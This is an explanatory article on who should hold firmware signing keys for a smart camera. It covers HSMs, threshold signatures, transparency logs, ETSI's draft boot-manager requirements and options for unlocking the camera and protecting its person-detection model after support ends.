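Binarly recommends keeping signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without releasing it. The vendor's build server sends the module the hash of a new release and gets back a signature. An intruder on the server cannot copy the key but can use the module to sign malicious software. Removing the intruder stops further signatures, but those already made remain valid until the vendor revokes them.

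Splitting the authority to sign makes such requests harder. Suppose the camera accepts a release only if it carries signatures from two of three keys, held by different people in different places. If each key has an independent probability p of being stolen in a given year, the probability that a thief obtains at least two is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p at 1%, this comes to about 0.03%. The vendor can also lose one key and still issue updates. But the thefts are not independent if all three people approve whatever the same compromised build server sends them, so at least one should check the release separately.

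Axis divides control differently for test and custom software. Both the owner and Axis must approve a custom image. The image runs on only one camera, identified by its serial number and chip ID, so a mistake can't spread to other cameras. The owner can refuse a custom image but can't create one alone, because only Axis holds the key that signs the certificate.

A transparency log, which is a public list of the hashes of all signed releases, makes misuse visible. Its operator can add entries but cannot remove or change them unnoticed. The camera installs an update only if it comes with proof that its hash is in the log. With a hash tree like the one used for large models, the proof for one release among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the camera can check it offline.

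Someone who steals the signing key then has to publish the malicious release's hash in the log before any camera will accept it. The vendor can spot the extra entry by comparing the log with its own release records. If a government forced the vendor to sign spyware for one household, that release's hash would also have to appear in the log. A log does not prevent the attack, and it helps only if someone watches it. Independent witnesses also need to confirm that the operator shows everyone the same log.

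### What the draft standard requires of key holders

ETSI's draft standard for boot managers doesn't decide who should hold the keys, but four of its requirements make the arrangement explicit.

| Requirement | What it demands | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| REQ-BM-AC-008 | Documentation of who or what decides which code may run, the default arrangement at sale, outside dependencies and how the arrangement can change | Always |
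| REQ-BM-AC-009 | For each way of transferring authority, documentation of who can start or approve the transfer, which components it covers and whether it is permanent | If the boot manager offers such a transfer |
| REQ-BM-AC-010 | Documentation of how others can check whether a piece of software is authorised, including the tools and public keys they need | Always |
| REQ-BM-AC-011 | Explicit authorisation of each transfer by the party named as competent, never as part of an automatic update or as a condition for continued operation | If the boot manager offers such a transfer |

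For the camera, the first document could state only that the vendor's key authorises the boot manager and the operating system, that the fuses hold the key's hash, and that nobody can change it. This would satisfy the requirement while giving the owner no authority. The documentation accompanies the boot manager, so it may reach the camera's manufacturer but never the buyer.

The rule on transfers is stronger. If the vendor sold its camera business, the buyer could not take over authority through an automatic update, or make owners choose between accepting its key and losing the use of their cameras. However, consent must come from the party named in the documentation, who may be the vendor rather than the owner.

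The draft's definitions do not include "authority transfer", so it is unclear whether replacing a vendor's stolen key counts as one. If it did, the vendor could not replace the key through an automatic update, the fastest remedy available. The more sensible reading is that authority stays with the vendor and only the key changes. ETSI itself notes that embedded devices often replace keys through authenticated updates.

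The device's manufacturer decides whether owners get keys. ETSI requires updateable boot managers to let the manufacturer install keys, but states that this "does not imply that end users can modify trust anchors". Where the keys are configurable, changing them requires either a person physically at the device or a signed instruction that the boot manager verifies. The first option would suit owners if the manufacturer chose to offer it.

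### The camera after support ends

Suppose the vendor ends support for the camera in January 2033. ETSI lists use beyond the support period among the foreseeable uses of a boot manager, and many owners will keep a camera that still works. If the vendor leaves the camera locked, owners can keep using the last approved software and model, preferably with the camera disconnected from the internet. But if the camera fetches its model's decryption key from a server at every start, person detection will stop working once the vendor shuts down the server.

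The fuses will still accept only the vendor's key. The vendor can get around this by signing a final boot manager that checks Linux against a key the owner adds. To fit ETSI's rule, the update should only offer the option, and the owner should have to switch it on separately. The vendor has several choices:

| The vendor's final step | What the owner can do | What happens to the vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
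| Leave everything locked | Use the last approved software without fixes | It keeps its existing protection |
| Accept models that the owner signs | Install another detector on an ageing Linux | It can stay encrypted |
| Accept the owner's key for Linux but not for the TEE | Repair Linux and keep the original detector | Linux cannot read it, but nobody fixes flaws in the TEE |
| Erase the model's key, then accept the owner's key for everything | Install any software and a replacement detector | The encrypted copy on the camera becomes unreadable |
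| Publish the private signing key | Install any software | Anyone who can install software on a camera can try to extract it |

Publishing the private key would recreate the PKfail problem. Attackers could sign malicious firmware for every camera whose owner had taken no action, and for newer products that used the same key. An unlock that works on one camera at a time avoids this.

Dividing control between Linux and the TEE comes closest to satisfying both sides, because the isolation designs already treat Linux as untrusted. It works only if the vendor put the detector in a TEE from the start. Even then, the owner could query the detector without limit and train a substitute on its outputs.

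If the detector runs under ordinary Linux, fully unlocking the camera exposes the detector unless its decryption key is first made unavailable. Google's DICE profile offers an automatic way to do this. Its sealing secret depends on which public keys verified boot accepts. If the first program includes the owner's key when it measures those keys, the camera derives a different secret and can no longer decrypt the stored detector, even though the owner now controls the camera.

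Phone owners already face a similar trade-off. Google's *GenAI Summarization API*, which lets apps use its Gemini Nano language model on a phone, does not support devices with unlocked boot managers. Android Authority reported that several AI features on Pixel phones stopped working when the owner unlocked the boot manager and came back when the owner locked it again. Some users got a few features running by disguising their phones as other devices. Refusing to run a model therefore protects it less than destroying its decryption key.

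By 2033 the camera's detector may have little commercial value, and the vendor could give it away. That would be best for owners, who could repair Linux and keep person detection. The main risk is that the vendor's newer cameras may run detectors trained from the old one, in which case publishing it would help attackers design clothing that fools cameras still on sale.
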